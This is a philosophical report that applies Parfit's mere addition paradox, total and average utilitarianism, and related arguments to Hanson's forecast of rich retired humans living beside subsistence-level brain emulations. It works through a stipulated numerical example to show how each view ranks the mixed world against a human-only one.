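# Rich retired humans beside emulations at subsistence: is the mixed world better than a human-only one?

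## The forecast, Parfit's puzzle and a worked example

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. One of its best-known puzzles comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who set it out at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked whether adding a second group, whose lives are worse but still worth living, to a well-off population makes the outcome worse. His cases were imaginary, with oceans or interstellar space between the groups. Beginning with *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson has developed a forecast much like one of these cases. He expects that once engineers can copy human brains as software, the copies will multiply until they earn little more than it costs to run them, while biological humans stop working and live well on what they own.

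In that future, which this report calls the mixed world, a few rich humans live beside very many copies at subsistence. The alternative is the human-only world, in which biological humans carry on and nobody makes copies. Which is better depends on what makes one population better than another, and philosophers disagree about that. It also depends on whether the forecast has the features that made Parfit's case puzzling.

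### What an em is

An em, short for brain emulation, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one person's brain, and so has that person's mental habits and style. In 1994 he called the same thing an upload and explained how to make one. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each small brain unit (a synapse, cell or cluster of cells) changes state as other units act on it. They would also need a way to take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer that ran the model using this record, and had real or virtual eyes and hands, should respond as the original person would.

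This doesn't require understanding how the brain thinks. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do knowing the programming language but very little about the program.

Unlike biological humans, ems can be copied and can run at different speeds. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, and a "kilo-em" lives through a thousand days while a human lives through one. A new copy is a trained adult with all the memories the em had when it was copied. Hanson calls all the em copies that descend from one original human a clan.

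As of late 2026, brain emulation is far away. Researchers have just released the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain, but modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach", according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) clarified in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" either.

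### The forecast

Hanson's argument about wages starts with an emulated contract lawyer who does not much care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. Hanson thinks she would plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, and that the copy might well do so if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. The copy can even start out in debt and pay off its hardware from its earnings.

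Some ems would refuse, but the ones who accept will keep making copies until pay falls to their minimum. Wages for contract lawyers then drop to near the lowest wage that any one capable em lawyer will take, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that em. The same happens in trades that no em has yet learned, since a copy can borrow to pay for its training. An em population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and lenders supply money, while human populations cannot grow like this because children take years to raise and teach.

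By 2016 Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. This would happen once about 1,000 scanned humans had given rise to ems who compete for jobs, and engineers had found about 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds. Subsistence here means income that just covers those running costs. In his forecast, ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task. The economy doubles every few weeks.

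Biological humans cannot earn wages in such an economy, and Hanson pictures them as something like today's retirees, with capital income from the shares, land, loans or computers they own. In the 1994 article, he tells ordinary readers that "you could stop working, yet get richer and richer", provided people hold the right mix of assets and the law lets investors collect from the ems they lend to. In the later book, humans' share of all wealth falls, but their total wealth still rises fast because overall wealth grows so quickly.

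Hanson's forecast is conditional on competitive markets with little regulation, and on ems arriving when other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability, so that em labour is worth paying for. Experts now doubt that order of arrival. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems with subjective experience, and 89% thought such systems unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. Respondents also thought the first ones would most likely be machine-learning systems, not brain simulations. If they are right, the age of em may never come in the form Hanson describes. The moral comparison does not depend on its coming, just as Parfit's did not depend on anyone living in his imagined worlds. But some details of the forecast affect whether Parfit's reasoning applies at all.

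### A, A+, B and Z

Parfit draws his populations as blocks whose width shows the number of people and whose height shows their quality of life. His puzzle relies mainly on four of these populations.

A is a population whose members all have the same high quality of life. B has twice as many people, each with a quality of life about four-fifths as high. Z is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) asks the reader to imagine the lives in Z as painless and drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes".

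The fourth population, A+, has everyone in A, at the same high level, plus an equal number of extra people. The extra people are worse off than the people in A, but their lives are well worth living.

The mere addition paradox comes from comparing these populations in pairs, beginning with A and A+. Parfit thinks that most of us could not honestly say it would have been better if the extra people in A+ had never existed, since their lives are good for them and bad for no one. He concludes only that A+ is not worse than A, so a person who sees no value in extra lives can still agree.

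Some readers will feel that they have no opinion about whether extra people should have existed. Parfit answers them with another case, A + Hell, in which the extra people are innocent, live in torment and would kill themselves if their torturers allowed it. Everyone thinks this outcome is worse than A. So everyone can, at least sometimes, compare a world with extra people to one without them, which makes it hard to maintain that one has no opinion.

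A+ and B contain the same number of people, so familiar principles apply when comparing them. In the move from A+ to B, the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses, and the two halves end up equal. Parfit adds an intermediate stage, Divided B, in which both halves are at B's level but still cannot reach one another. This shows that a change in the environment could bring both halves to that level without anyone taking anything from anyone else. Anyone who denies that the change is an improvement must hold that the condition of the best-off people matters most. Parfit calls this the Elitist View, and few people would accept it for the actual world.

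B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, so B cannot be worse than A. Yet most people who compare A and B directly think B is worse, because it has twice as many people and every one of them is worse off. The two judgements about A+ and this one are each plausible, but they contradict one another. Looking back on the puzzle in *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) says that the two about A+ are the hardest to deny. If so, the belief that B is worse than A seems to be the one we must give up.

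A real solution to the puzzle has to find something wrong with A+ when A and A+ are the only options, which is why much of what follows compares the two. Someone could instead argue that A+ must be worse than A because A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A. Parfit points out that this only uses two of the beliefs to reject the third, and the same kind of argument works against any of them.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

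Suppose someone believes that A+ is positively better than A, because extra good lives are a good thing. Then B, which is better than A+, is also better than A. By the same argument, a further population, C, which stands to B as B stands to A, is better than B, and so on down to Z. The argument ends in what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by their sum of welfare reaches this conclusion in a single step, since enough tiny amounts add up to more than any large one. Parfit compares this to milk bottles, where the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each.

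Someone who believes only that A+ is *not worse* than A can stop following the argument at an earlier step. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z, but the same need not hold for "not worse than". Parfit's example is a literary prize with one novelist and two poets, the second poet slightly better than the first. Poets and novelists can be compared only roughly, so it may be that the first poet is not worse than the novelist, and the novelist is not worse than the second poet, even though the first poet is worse than the second.

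Parfit thought this reply was sound but limited. He then built a second argument to avoid it, replacing A+ with a case closer to Hanson's forecast.

### Which of these is the mixed world?

The obvious match is between the human-only world and A, and between the mixed world and A+. A well-off group is there in both outcomes, and one of the outcomes also has extra people who are worse off. But Parfit attached conditions to the addition, and the forecast has to be held up against them. In Parfit's definition, adding people to an outcome counts as mere addition when three things are true:

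1. The added people's lives are worth living.
2. Nobody else is better or worse off because of them.
3. Their being there involves no social injustice.

Parfit also stipulates that the two groups in A+ do not know of each other and could not communicate. A+ is the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with the worse-off group living in the Americas, and A is the same world with the Americas empty. He needs this stipulation for the third condition. If people knew about the inequality and could remove it, leaving it in place might be unjust, and one could then object to A+ without saying anything about the value of extra lives.

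Parfit's puzzle depends less than one might think on the two groups' ignorance of each other. He gives another version in which both groups live in one society, and the extra people are worse off because they have a handicap that nobody can cure, such as deafness. It is no easier to believe that these people should never have existed. So Parfit needed an inequality that no injustice had produced, and separating the groups was a convenient way to get one.

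Humans and ems know about each other. They trade, lend, borrow and live under the same laws, or under laws that one group makes for the other. Whether the result is unjust is a large question, since the ems' work pays for the humans' retirement. The second condition is easier to judge, and the mixed world fails it because ems affect humans a great deal. If Hanson is right, ems make humans richer. Adding lives worth living is a benign addition, rather than a mere addition, when it also makes everyone already there better off.

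Parfit's second argument also relies on additions of this kind. In the 1986 version, he compares A+, a world in which humans have settled one other planet, with a much more populous future called Alpha. Everyone in A+ is better off in Alpha, where they live at level 105. Alpha also has a great many extra groups across the galaxy who live at level 45. Parfit concludes that Alpha is better than A+, which is a stronger claim than that it isn't worse. To deny it, one has to say that it would have been no worse if the extra people had never lived *and* everyone else had been worse off. That is harder to believe than anything in the first version of the paradox. Like Alpha, the mixed world benefits the people at the top and adds many others at a lower level. But its inequality isn't innocent as Alpha's is, because in Alpha the distances between the stars prevent the better-off from helping the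 rest, and no such distance separates a human shareholder from an em.

The mixed world differs from Z, where nobody lives well, because it includes billions of humans who live very well. If the forecast holds, they live better than anyone would have in the human-only world. By Parfit's own account, this affects how bad the outcome seems. He finds Z hard to accept because people's lives are barely worth living and most of the good things in life have gone, both at once. Parfit thinks Z would be less repugnant if it kept the best things in life, even spread so thinly that each person had one of them once, though it would still be hard to prefer to a world of ten billion excellent lives. In the mixed world the best things remain plentiful, at least for its humans.

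Ems make one of Parfit's remarks look dated. He held that nobody could face a choice between A and Z in practice, because raising each person even to a life barely worth living takes a lot of resources, which leaves too little for a vast population. He thought the choice was "merely technically impossible" and that this was no reason to ignore the comparison. An em needs hardware, power and cooling, but no childhood. If minds become that cheap, a lightly regulated market might produce the very large, low-income populations that philosophers have used as a thought experiment.

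### Subsistence is an income, not a welfare level

An em's low wages do not by themselves show that its welfare is low. Subsistence refers only to what an em earns, whereas welfare is how good a life is for the one who lives it, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. For most humans in history, low wages and low welfare have gone together closely enough, because people at subsistence were hungry and often ill. But Hanson stresses that ems who are poor in the economist's sense need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death, and that they spend their leisure in virtual surroundings of great comfort and beauty. He adds elsewhere in the book that their poverty would not bring the pain of low status, because most of the people around them would be just as poor.

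The economist Bryan Caplan quotes that passage in a 2016 Econlib critique and says it greatly overstates how good em lives would be, even on Hanson's own terms. He is also unimpressed by the thought that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, had the same fate. He says that telling a parent this about their child would make the parent feel worse.

Hanson's account of wages supports two different conclusions about ems' welfare. His 1994 article names two points at which wages could stop falling. The first is when almost no capable em thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. The makers of the last copies would then have judged those copies' lives only just worth having, which suggests welfare near zero. The second is when an even lower standard of living would damage ems' work by more than it saved. Competition itself would then maintain a certain quality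 of life, and Hanson relies on this when he says that productive people are happier.

The market in copies would select for capable ems who are willing to work for very little and who, as Hanson puts it, "value life even when life is hard". Such ems would probably say that their lives were worth living, and they might be right. But the market would favor them partly for their strong desire to exist, and an em can have that desire without having a good life.

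Hanson expects em lives to be of a quality similar to ours. The respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey leaned slightly towards expecting the welfare of digital minds to be positive overall, but reached no consensus. They were considering a future in which machine-learning systems come before ems, so their answers are weak evidence about em welfare. It is therefore sensible to treat em welfare as a parameter and work out what each view implies at one value, then at others.

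### The worked example

The figures below are stipulations, not estimates. They specify one version of each world so that we can compare how the different views rank the same pair.

| World | Group | Number | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Humans | 10 billion | 80 |
| Mixed | Humans | 10 billion | 90 |
| Mixed | Ems | 1 trillion | 5 |

Parfit gives A ten billion people when he states the Repugnant Conclusion. The rise from 80 to 90 represents Hanson's claim that humans get rich. The rise is deliberately modest because income is not the same as welfare, for humans or for ems, and people who are already comfortable may not gain much from more money. One trillion ems is a hundred for every human, though Hanson speaks of trillions.

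The ems' welfare level of 5 is far below what Hanson expects and close to that of the people in Z, but it is above zero, so Parfit's first condition holds. The two worlds are hardest to compare when this number is low but positive. If ems lived at 80, as well as humans do in the human-only world, most of the inequality would disappear and there would be little left to argue about. At −5, they would be worse off than if they had never existed, and hardly anyone would defend creating a trillion of them.

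The example also assumes that ems are conscious, that their welfare counts as much as a human's, and that each em counts as one life, however fast or briefly it runs. People dispute all of these assumptions. The numbers are there to show the arithmetic. Nobody could measure the difference between a 5 and a 6, and Parfit would have disliked such precision because he believed that lives can be compared only roughly.

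We first rank these worlds using three families of views, each of which assumes that other things are equal. On the total view, one population is better than another if it has more welfare in total, and on the average view, if it has more welfare per life. Egalitarians hold that inequality between people is bad in itself, but they usually combine this with another concern, such as total welfare, which can outweigh it.

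## The total view: the mixed world is better

On the total view, the better world is the one with more total welfare. In the human-only world, ten billion humans at level 80 have 800 billion units of welfare. The mixed world has 5,900 billion units, of which 900 billion belong to ten billion humans at level 90 and 5,000 billion to a trillion ems at level 5. That is more than seven times as much welfare, though about 85% of it belongs to ems whose lives are only just worth living.

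The size of that lead depends on the stipulated figures, but the ranking mostly does not. If ems live at level w, the mixed world's total in billions is 900 + 1,000w, which exceeds the human-only world's 800 whenever w is above −0.1. If humans are at least as well off with ems as without them, any number of ems at any level above zero puts the mixed world ahead. A totalist (someone who holds the total view) can therefore be confident of the ranking while being very unsure how many ems there will be and how good their lives will be.

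| Ems' welfare level | Mixed world's total (billions) | Against 800 billion for humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80,900 | Better |
| 5 | 5,900 | Better |
| 1 | 1,900 | Better |
| −0.1 | 800 | Equal |
| −1 | −100 | Worse |
| −5 | −4,100 | Worse |

With a trillion ems whose welfare is close to zero, a small error in estimating the welfare of each can change which world is better. Ems at level 1 more than double the welfare of the human-only world, while ems at −1 make the mixed world worse than a world with nobody in it. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, warns that we may easily mistake a life at −1 for a life at 2, because judging a life means weighing many different goods and bads. He uses this to question people's dislike of worlds where welfare is low, but it is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the mixed world's total is positive.

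The example gives every em the same welfare level, however long it lasts. Since most ems in the forecast are temporary copies, a more careful sum would add up welfare over the time each em experiences. The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think experienced time is the right measure of what a longer life is worth to a fast digital mind. On that measure, how the time is divided among copies doesn't matter, so a thousand copies that each last one day add as much welfare as one em that lives for a thousand equally good days.

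### Hanson's own comparison

In an online exchange with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI who strongly disliked his forecast, Hanson compared a future in which humanity continues as it has without ems to one in which ems arrive as he expects. He said the arrival of ems would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway "with a similar quality of life", and that this sounded good to him. He seems to mean that humans would live about as well as they would have without ems. If so, he preferred the world with ems even while assuming that humans would benefit less than he forecasts.

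He also said that this "isn't a realistic choice". He thinks people overestimate their influence on such large and distant matters. Nobody gets to choose between ems, some other kind of AI and nothing. At most, people could bring an em world about slightly sooner or make the transition a bit more stable. This affects what anyone should do about ems, but not which of the two worlds is better.

A few years later, Caplan tried to get numbers out of him. In June 2016, on Econlib, he asked Hanson to rate three things on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise:

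1. Earth as it currently exists.
2. The age of em as Hanson describes it.
3. The same future, but with humans dying out before one objective year has passed, meaning a year by the calendar and not as fast ems experience it.

Hanson reinterpreted the questions before rating the scenarios. Because Caplan had asked about extinction, Hanson assumed that he wanted a value for the entire future. He therefore took "Earth as it currently exists" to mean a future in which neither ems nor any other AI ever appear and humans continue until they naturally die out, and rated it 2. He rated reaching the em stage 5, because it brings a decent chance of continuing further, and lowered that to 4.9 if biological humans die out a year later.

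So some of the gap between 2 and 5, and perhaps most of it, comes from whatever might follow the age of em, an era Hanson expects to last only a year or two by the calendar. The gap does not come from a head count of humans and ems living side by side. But in *Choices*, the chapter of *The Age of Em* on whether the em world is good or bad, Hanson treats later ages as outside the book's scope and considers only the em era.

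The scale's zero is the worst possible future, which is presumably far worse than an empty one, so a 5 isn't two and a half times as good as a 2. Differences between ratings are more informative. By Hanson's ratings, the extinction of biological humans would cancel about a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the em stage.

Caplan, who thinks no number of ems could make up for human extinction, was appalled. Hanson replied on Econlib that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge. That is consistent, and it's what a totalist should say. In the worked example, losing every human would cost 900 billion units, more than all the welfare in the human-only world. But the ems would still have 5,000 billion, so the total view ranks an em-only world well above the human-only one. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the total view.

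Hanson insisted to Caplan that he was an expert on facts, not values, and his ratings come with no argument for adding up welfare. Huemer offers one that starts from a premise many people who reject the total view would accept.

### Adding people while everyone else gains

The premise is Huemer's Benign Addition Principle: adding worthwhile lives while also making everyone already there better off makes a world better with respect to utility. "With respect to utility" means considering only how well people's lives go, and setting aside justice, freedom, knowledge and anything else that might matter.

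In a mere addition, the humans would stay at 80, and the case for the mixed world would depend entirely on whether extra lives count for anything. Many people think they don't. But if humans rise from 80 to 90, as in the example (whether they really would is a separate question), those people also have a reason to prefer the mixed world. Huemer makes this point about his own example. Everyone agrees that we should count the people who exist in both outcomes, and some think we should also count those who exist in only one, but the larger world is better either way.

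He supports the principle with another, Modal Pareto. If everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, then the first is better. The humans would rather live at 90 than at 80. The ems would decline if we offered to turn their world into the human-only one.

In *Future Generations* (2000), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses a more cautious relative of the principle, the Dominance Addition Condition. Under this condition, raising the welfare of everyone already there and adding lives with positive welfare doesn't make a population *worse*. The condition implies that the mixed world is not worse than the human-only world, whereas Huemer's principle implies that it is better.

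Arrhenius used this condition instead of the usual principle about mere addition because that principle is controversial. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) reports that even Parfit told him privately that he had doubts about it when the added people are much worse off than everyone else, as ems at level 5 are beside humans at 90. Someone who shares these doubts can't rely on mere addition to defend the mixed world, but may still be persuaded by the fact that humans gain.

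It is less clear how persuaded they should be. If we think that extra lives add nothing, the humans' gain is enough to make the mixed world better. If we think that adding many poor lives can make a world worse, we have no particular reason to expect a gain of 10 for each human to outweigh the harm of adding a hundred ems for each human. Much of the appeal of benign addition comes from the thought that adding good lives doesn't make a world worse, and the people who most dislike the mixed world deny this.

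Accepting benign addition also has an unwelcome consequence. Huemer combines it with two other principles. One is that if two worlds have the same people, the one with more total welfare, more average welfare and more equality is better. The other is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In his example, a million people live at welfare level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding 99 million people at level 1 is an improvement, by benign addition. Moving all 100 million to level 3 is a further improvement, because it raises the total and the average and removes the inequality. By transitivity, a world of 100 million people at level 3 is better than a world of a million at level 100.

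The same steps work on our example. The mixed world has an average welfare of about 5.8. If every human and every em were at level 6 instead, the total would rise from 5,900 billion to 6,060 billion and the inequality would disappear. If that equal world is better than the mixed world, and the mixed world is better than the human-only world, then a world of a little over a trillion people at level 6 is better than a world of ten billion at level 80. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, or very close to it, and the argument doesn't assume the total view.

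Arrhenius proves something similar from his weaker condition. No ranking of populations can satisfy three conditions (Dominance Addition, a mild aversion to inequality, and a rule that higher welfare for everyone is better) while placing some excellent population at least as high as every population of lives barely worth living. Teruji Thomas notes in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* that the "not worse" version gives a weaker result than the full Repugnant Conclusion, showing only that the excellent population fails to be at least as good as some vast poor one.

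Huemer accepts the argument's conclusion and adopts the total view. Matthew Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, responds differently. He accepts that adding worse-off people with good lives, who harm no one, leaves a world at least as good as before, and that then making everyone equally well off improves it. But he denies that a vast population with drab lives is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He thinks we have to add up gains and losses when some people would gain from a change and others would lose, but may judge lives as wholes when everyone within each world lives equally well. This means that "better than" is no longer transitive, which most philosophers find hard to accept. Still, on Rendall's view we can think well of the mixed world without having to prefer Parfit's Z.

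Another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion starts from one person's prospects instead of whole populations. Francis (2023) discusses one such argument, by the philosopher Jacob Nebel, in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*. Nebel's argument relies on the Probable Addition Principle, which says that one prospect is better for you than another if it makes you better off in every case where you would have existed anyway and gives you a life worth living in some cases where you would not have existed.

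Suppose that 1.01 trillion possible people each have an equal chance of occupying any place in the example. In the human-only world, each has one chance in 101 of living at level 80 and otherwise never exists. In the mixed world, each has one chance in 101 of living at level 90 and otherwise lives at level 5. On Nebel's principle, the mixed world is a better prospect for each of them.

Francis isn't convinced by the principle. *If you exist*, you are certain of an excellent life in the human-only world and almost certain of a mediocre one in the mixed world, so it isn't unreasonable to think the mixed world is the worse prospect. Many philosophers also deny that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Francis then derives the Repugnant Conclusion from a premise that is harder to reject, that being sure of a good life if you exist is better for you than being sure of a bad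 one if you exist. This helps the totalist against people who thought the Repugnant Conclusion was easy to avoid. It gives less support to the mixed world, because Francis gives up the probable-addition step, which is the step that closely resembles the forecast.

### Better lives or more lives

Armstrong's objection was simpler. When Hanson suggested that he must think the lives of typical animals, and of typical humans in history, were not worth living, Armstrong replied that he would prefer those lives to have been better, not more numerous. Hanson also suspected him of wanting a future run by people like himself. Armstrong said he would gladly accept a world without academics, males, himself or any copy of him if that would avoid Hanson's scenario. He saw that scenario as full of death and short on individual choice, with possibly a lot of pain.

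Hanson accepted that he and Armstrong might disagree about how to trade the number and length of lives against their quality. He said his analysis could still help Armstrong because it predicts what happens with little regulation, and anyone who wants a different future needs to know that first. This is a fair defense of the forecast, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's objection.

Totalists value better lives as well as additional ones. Raising a trillion ems from level 5 to level 6 would add 1,000 billion units of welfare, which is more than the human-only world contains. If the same resources could support half as many ems at level 12, a totalist would prefer that, because the ems' total welfare would be 6,000 billion instead of 5,000 billion. Armstrong and the totalist might therefore agree on quite a lot of policy.

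But a future with fewer, happier ems is a third option, and the comparison here is between the mixed world and a world with no ems. Here, "better, not more" could mean that extra lives add no value, in which case the mixed world is better because the humans gain. Or it could mean that extra lives of low quality make the world worse. Armstrong's complaints about death and pain are reasons to think the ems' lives would be bad, and a totalist will agree with him if those lives are worse than no life at all. If they are worth living despite the death and pain, he needs a reason other than the ems' welfare to wish they didn't exist.

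It is hard to tell at what level a life becomes worth living, even for humans. One participant in the same discussion, a 56-year-old translator with a beloved husband and cat and a holiday to look forward to, did not want to die. But if someone proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would ask, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" A person or an em can want to go on living without thinking that their life was worth starting.

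Huemer describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Jon and Mary are wondering whether to have a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to. They have the child, Sally, anyway. Twenty years later, at dinner with the whole family, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. This is the same judgement in the past tense, yet what seemed sensible advice is now unreasonable and offensive. Huemer concludes that we are biased towards people who already exist. No ems exist yet, so it is easy to say that the world would be better without them, but it would be harder to say so to a trillion ems who were glad to be alive.

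He also thinks that our feelings barely respond to very large numbers. We picture a billion people and a trillion people in much the same way, so the mixed world's huge population, its main advantage on the total view, has almost no effect on our first reaction to it. Hanson cites survey evidence in *Choices* that fits this. People who compared possible societies in 2050 cared mostly about how honest, warm and caring their members would be, and little about population, pleasure or poverty. This doesn't show that numbers matter morally, but it does suggest that a strong dislike of the mixed world is weak evidence against the total view, since we would probably feel the same dislike whether or not the numbers mattered.

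### Turning human wealth into more ems

On the total view, the mixed world is better than the human-only one, but a world with more ems in place of the rich humans would be better still if the humans' wealth could support enough of them.

In the worked example, bringing all ten billion humans back down from 90 to 80, the level they would have had without ems, loses 100 billion units. Twenty billion extra ems at level 5 would make up for that, which is two per human and only 2% more ems than before. Making up for having no humans at all would take 180 billion extra ems, or 18 per human. In either case, adding more ems than that would be an improvement on the total view.

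Shulman and Bostrom explain why the resources might well stretch that far. Digital minds need no food or housing, and running one will probably come to cost far less than keeping a human alive. They consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of em life. At the welfare levels in the example, and if a month feels as long to an em as to a human, giving the energy to ems would produce between six and seven times as much welfare.

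The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain so much more from resources than others lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Parfit thought it hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as ours, but saw that a large enough number of people could have the same effect. Ems at subsistence would have this effect even if none of them were especially happy. Because ems can be copied so quickly, Shulman and Bostrom expect that population growth could make their claims to transfers "effectively insatiable". They think simply giving way to such claims could be disastrous for humanity, and do not recommend it.

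The Benign Addition Principle doesn't directly support this further step, because it would make the humans worse off. People who came to favor the mixed world because everyone in it gains therefore need not take the step. A totalist has no such reason to stop, and should regard a world of comfortable human shareholders as an inefficient way of producing welfare.

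## The average view: the mixed world is worse, unless lives are counted differently

Few philosophers accept the average view, which ranks populations by their welfare per life. In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) mentions one recent exception, Michael Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), and defends a modified version of the view.

Grill takes averages seriously because we can learn so little from a total about how people are doing. If all we know about a population is that its total welfare is huge, its members may be flourishing, or there may be very many of them with lives barely worth living. But if we know that the average is very high, many of them must have great lives. Grill also thinks averaging fits what most of us want for the future. We hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives, but we don't hope that there will be a lot of them.

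Cases like the mixed world make averaging attractive. Its total is far higher than the human-only world's, but ninety-nine of every hundred people in it live at level 5. As Francis's objection to Nebel showed, someone who is sure to exist has much better prospects in the human-only world.

### Every human gains and the average falls

In the worked example, average welfare falls from 80 to about 5.84, which is 5,900 billion units divided among 1,010 billion lives. Yet nobody's welfare falls, since every human goes from 80 to 90 and the ems have no earlier level to fall from. The average drops because it now covers a different group, only 1% of whom are human, just as the average height in a room drops when a class of children walks in.

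The humans gain 100 billion units in total, or 0.1 for each em. The ems' arrival therefore raises the average only if their own welfare level plus 0.1 is higher than 80, the average in the human-only world. Ems would need to live at about 79.9, almost exactly as well as humans do in that world.

Making the humans richer hardly raises the average. With ems at level 5, humans would have to reach level 7,580 to keep the average at 80. Having fewer ems would raise it far more. With up to 1.3 billion ems at level 5, fewer than one for every seven humans, the average would stay above 80 and the mixed world would be better.

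On the average view, the mixed world is worse even though everyone already there gains and everyone added has a life worth living. An averagist (someone who holds this view) must therefore reject Huemer's Benign Addition Principle, and even Arrhenius's more cautious condition. The averagist can answer that what matters about a population is how well it does as a whole, and that this one does badly.

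That answer is easier to accept about ems who don't exist yet than about the humans, whose gains barely change the average. Grill acknowledges that the welfare of someone alive today seems to matter in itself, and that its value shouldn't depend on how many other people there are. Grill would therefore average only over future people with lives worth living and value everyone else in some other way, but leaves open how to combine the two. On this divided view, the humans' gain counts in the mixed world's favor and the ems' low average counts against it, so we can't rank the worlds until we decide how much weight each gets.

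### Whose lives go into the average

These figures leave out the roughly 110 billion humans who have already died, but the average view, taken literally, covers every life that is ever lived. Suppose the lives of those who have died averaged 3, which allows for how many of them died young. The human-only world's average is then 9.4 and the mixed world's is 5.6. The mixed world is still worse, but ems now need to live at only about 9.3, instead of 79.9, to keep the average from falling.

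If past lives were worse than that, the mixed world could be better even with ems who were worse off. If past lives averaged below about −1.7, it would be better with ems at 5. On this view, whether it would be good to create ems depends partly on facts about the distant past, such as infant mortality in the Bronze Age.

Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023), Jeff McMahan raised it in 1981. Parfit added the example of the ancient Egyptians, whose welfare seems obviously irrelevant to whether anyone should have a child now.

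Humans are also only a small part of the past. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that as the background population (lives that our choices don't affect) becomes very large, the average view's rankings converge on those of a critical-level view. On that view, adding a life makes the world better only if the life's welfare exceeds a fixed level, which here is the average welfare of the background population.

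The reason is easiest to see in the formula. Suppose there are Z background lives with average welfare c, and we add a population X. The overall average changes by

(the sum, over everyone in X, of their welfare minus c) ÷ (the number in X + Z).

When Z is enormous, the denominator of this fraction is almost the same for every population we might add, so the ranking depends on the numerator. Because the numerator is a sum, the average view then ranks these populations as an additive view would.

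With a background average of 3, the human-only world scores 10 billion × 77, or 770 billion. The mixed world scores 10 billion × 87 plus a trillion × 2, or 2,870 billion. A large enough background of lives at level 3 would therefore make the mixed world better. Tarsney and Thomas give a condition for how large the background must be, which here comes to about 357 billion lives, more than the number of past humans.

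Past animals are numerous enough to change the average view's conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, conservatively, that at least 660,000 trillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. When they weight each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, they still get the equivalent of about ten trillion lives. They think the average welfare of these animals is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative. If it is zero, 147 billion background lives are enough to make the mixed world better, so an averagist who counts mammals should agree with the totalist about it.

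This depends on a guess about animal welfare and on the assumption that there are no alien civilizations. If most background lives belong to advanced alien civilizations, Tarsney and Thomas say that "all bets are off", since those lives could be very good or very bad. If the background population is extremely large, the mixed world is better when the average welfare of the background lives is below 5.1 and worse when it is above.

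It even gives outsiders a way to manipulate averagists. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an averagist and everyone in Andromeda is a totalist. The Andromedans could create a huge number of small animals with welfare near zero and send us proof that they exist, and we would then choose as totalists do. In our example, they would need 147 billion animals.

### Leaving out the past

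Tarsney and Thomas have several objections to the obvious response, which is to leave out the lives we cannot affect and average over the rest. If an act makes our part of the universe better on average but the universe as a whole worse, it is hard to see why we should do it. They also describe two averagists who each ignore the past and end up working against each other.

The earlier averagist must create either a person at level 0, who will be dead by the time the later averagist chooses, or a person at −1, who will live after that choice. The later averagist must then create either three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If the first person was at 0, the later averagist ignores that life because it is over, and creates the one person at 6. If the first person is at −1, that life counts, and creating three people at 5 gives the better average. The earlier averagist, who counts everyone,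 foresees an average of 3 if the first person is at 0 and 3.5 if the first person is at −1, and so creates the person at −1. Both averagists would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Leaving out the past also doesn't remove every large background population. Tarsney and Thomas point out that most of our choices barely affect how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, so a future-only average would still include a great many lives we can't do much about.

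Grill excludes the Egyptians differently, by averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone born in each year and then adding up the yearly averages. Ancient Egypt adds the same amount to both worlds, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

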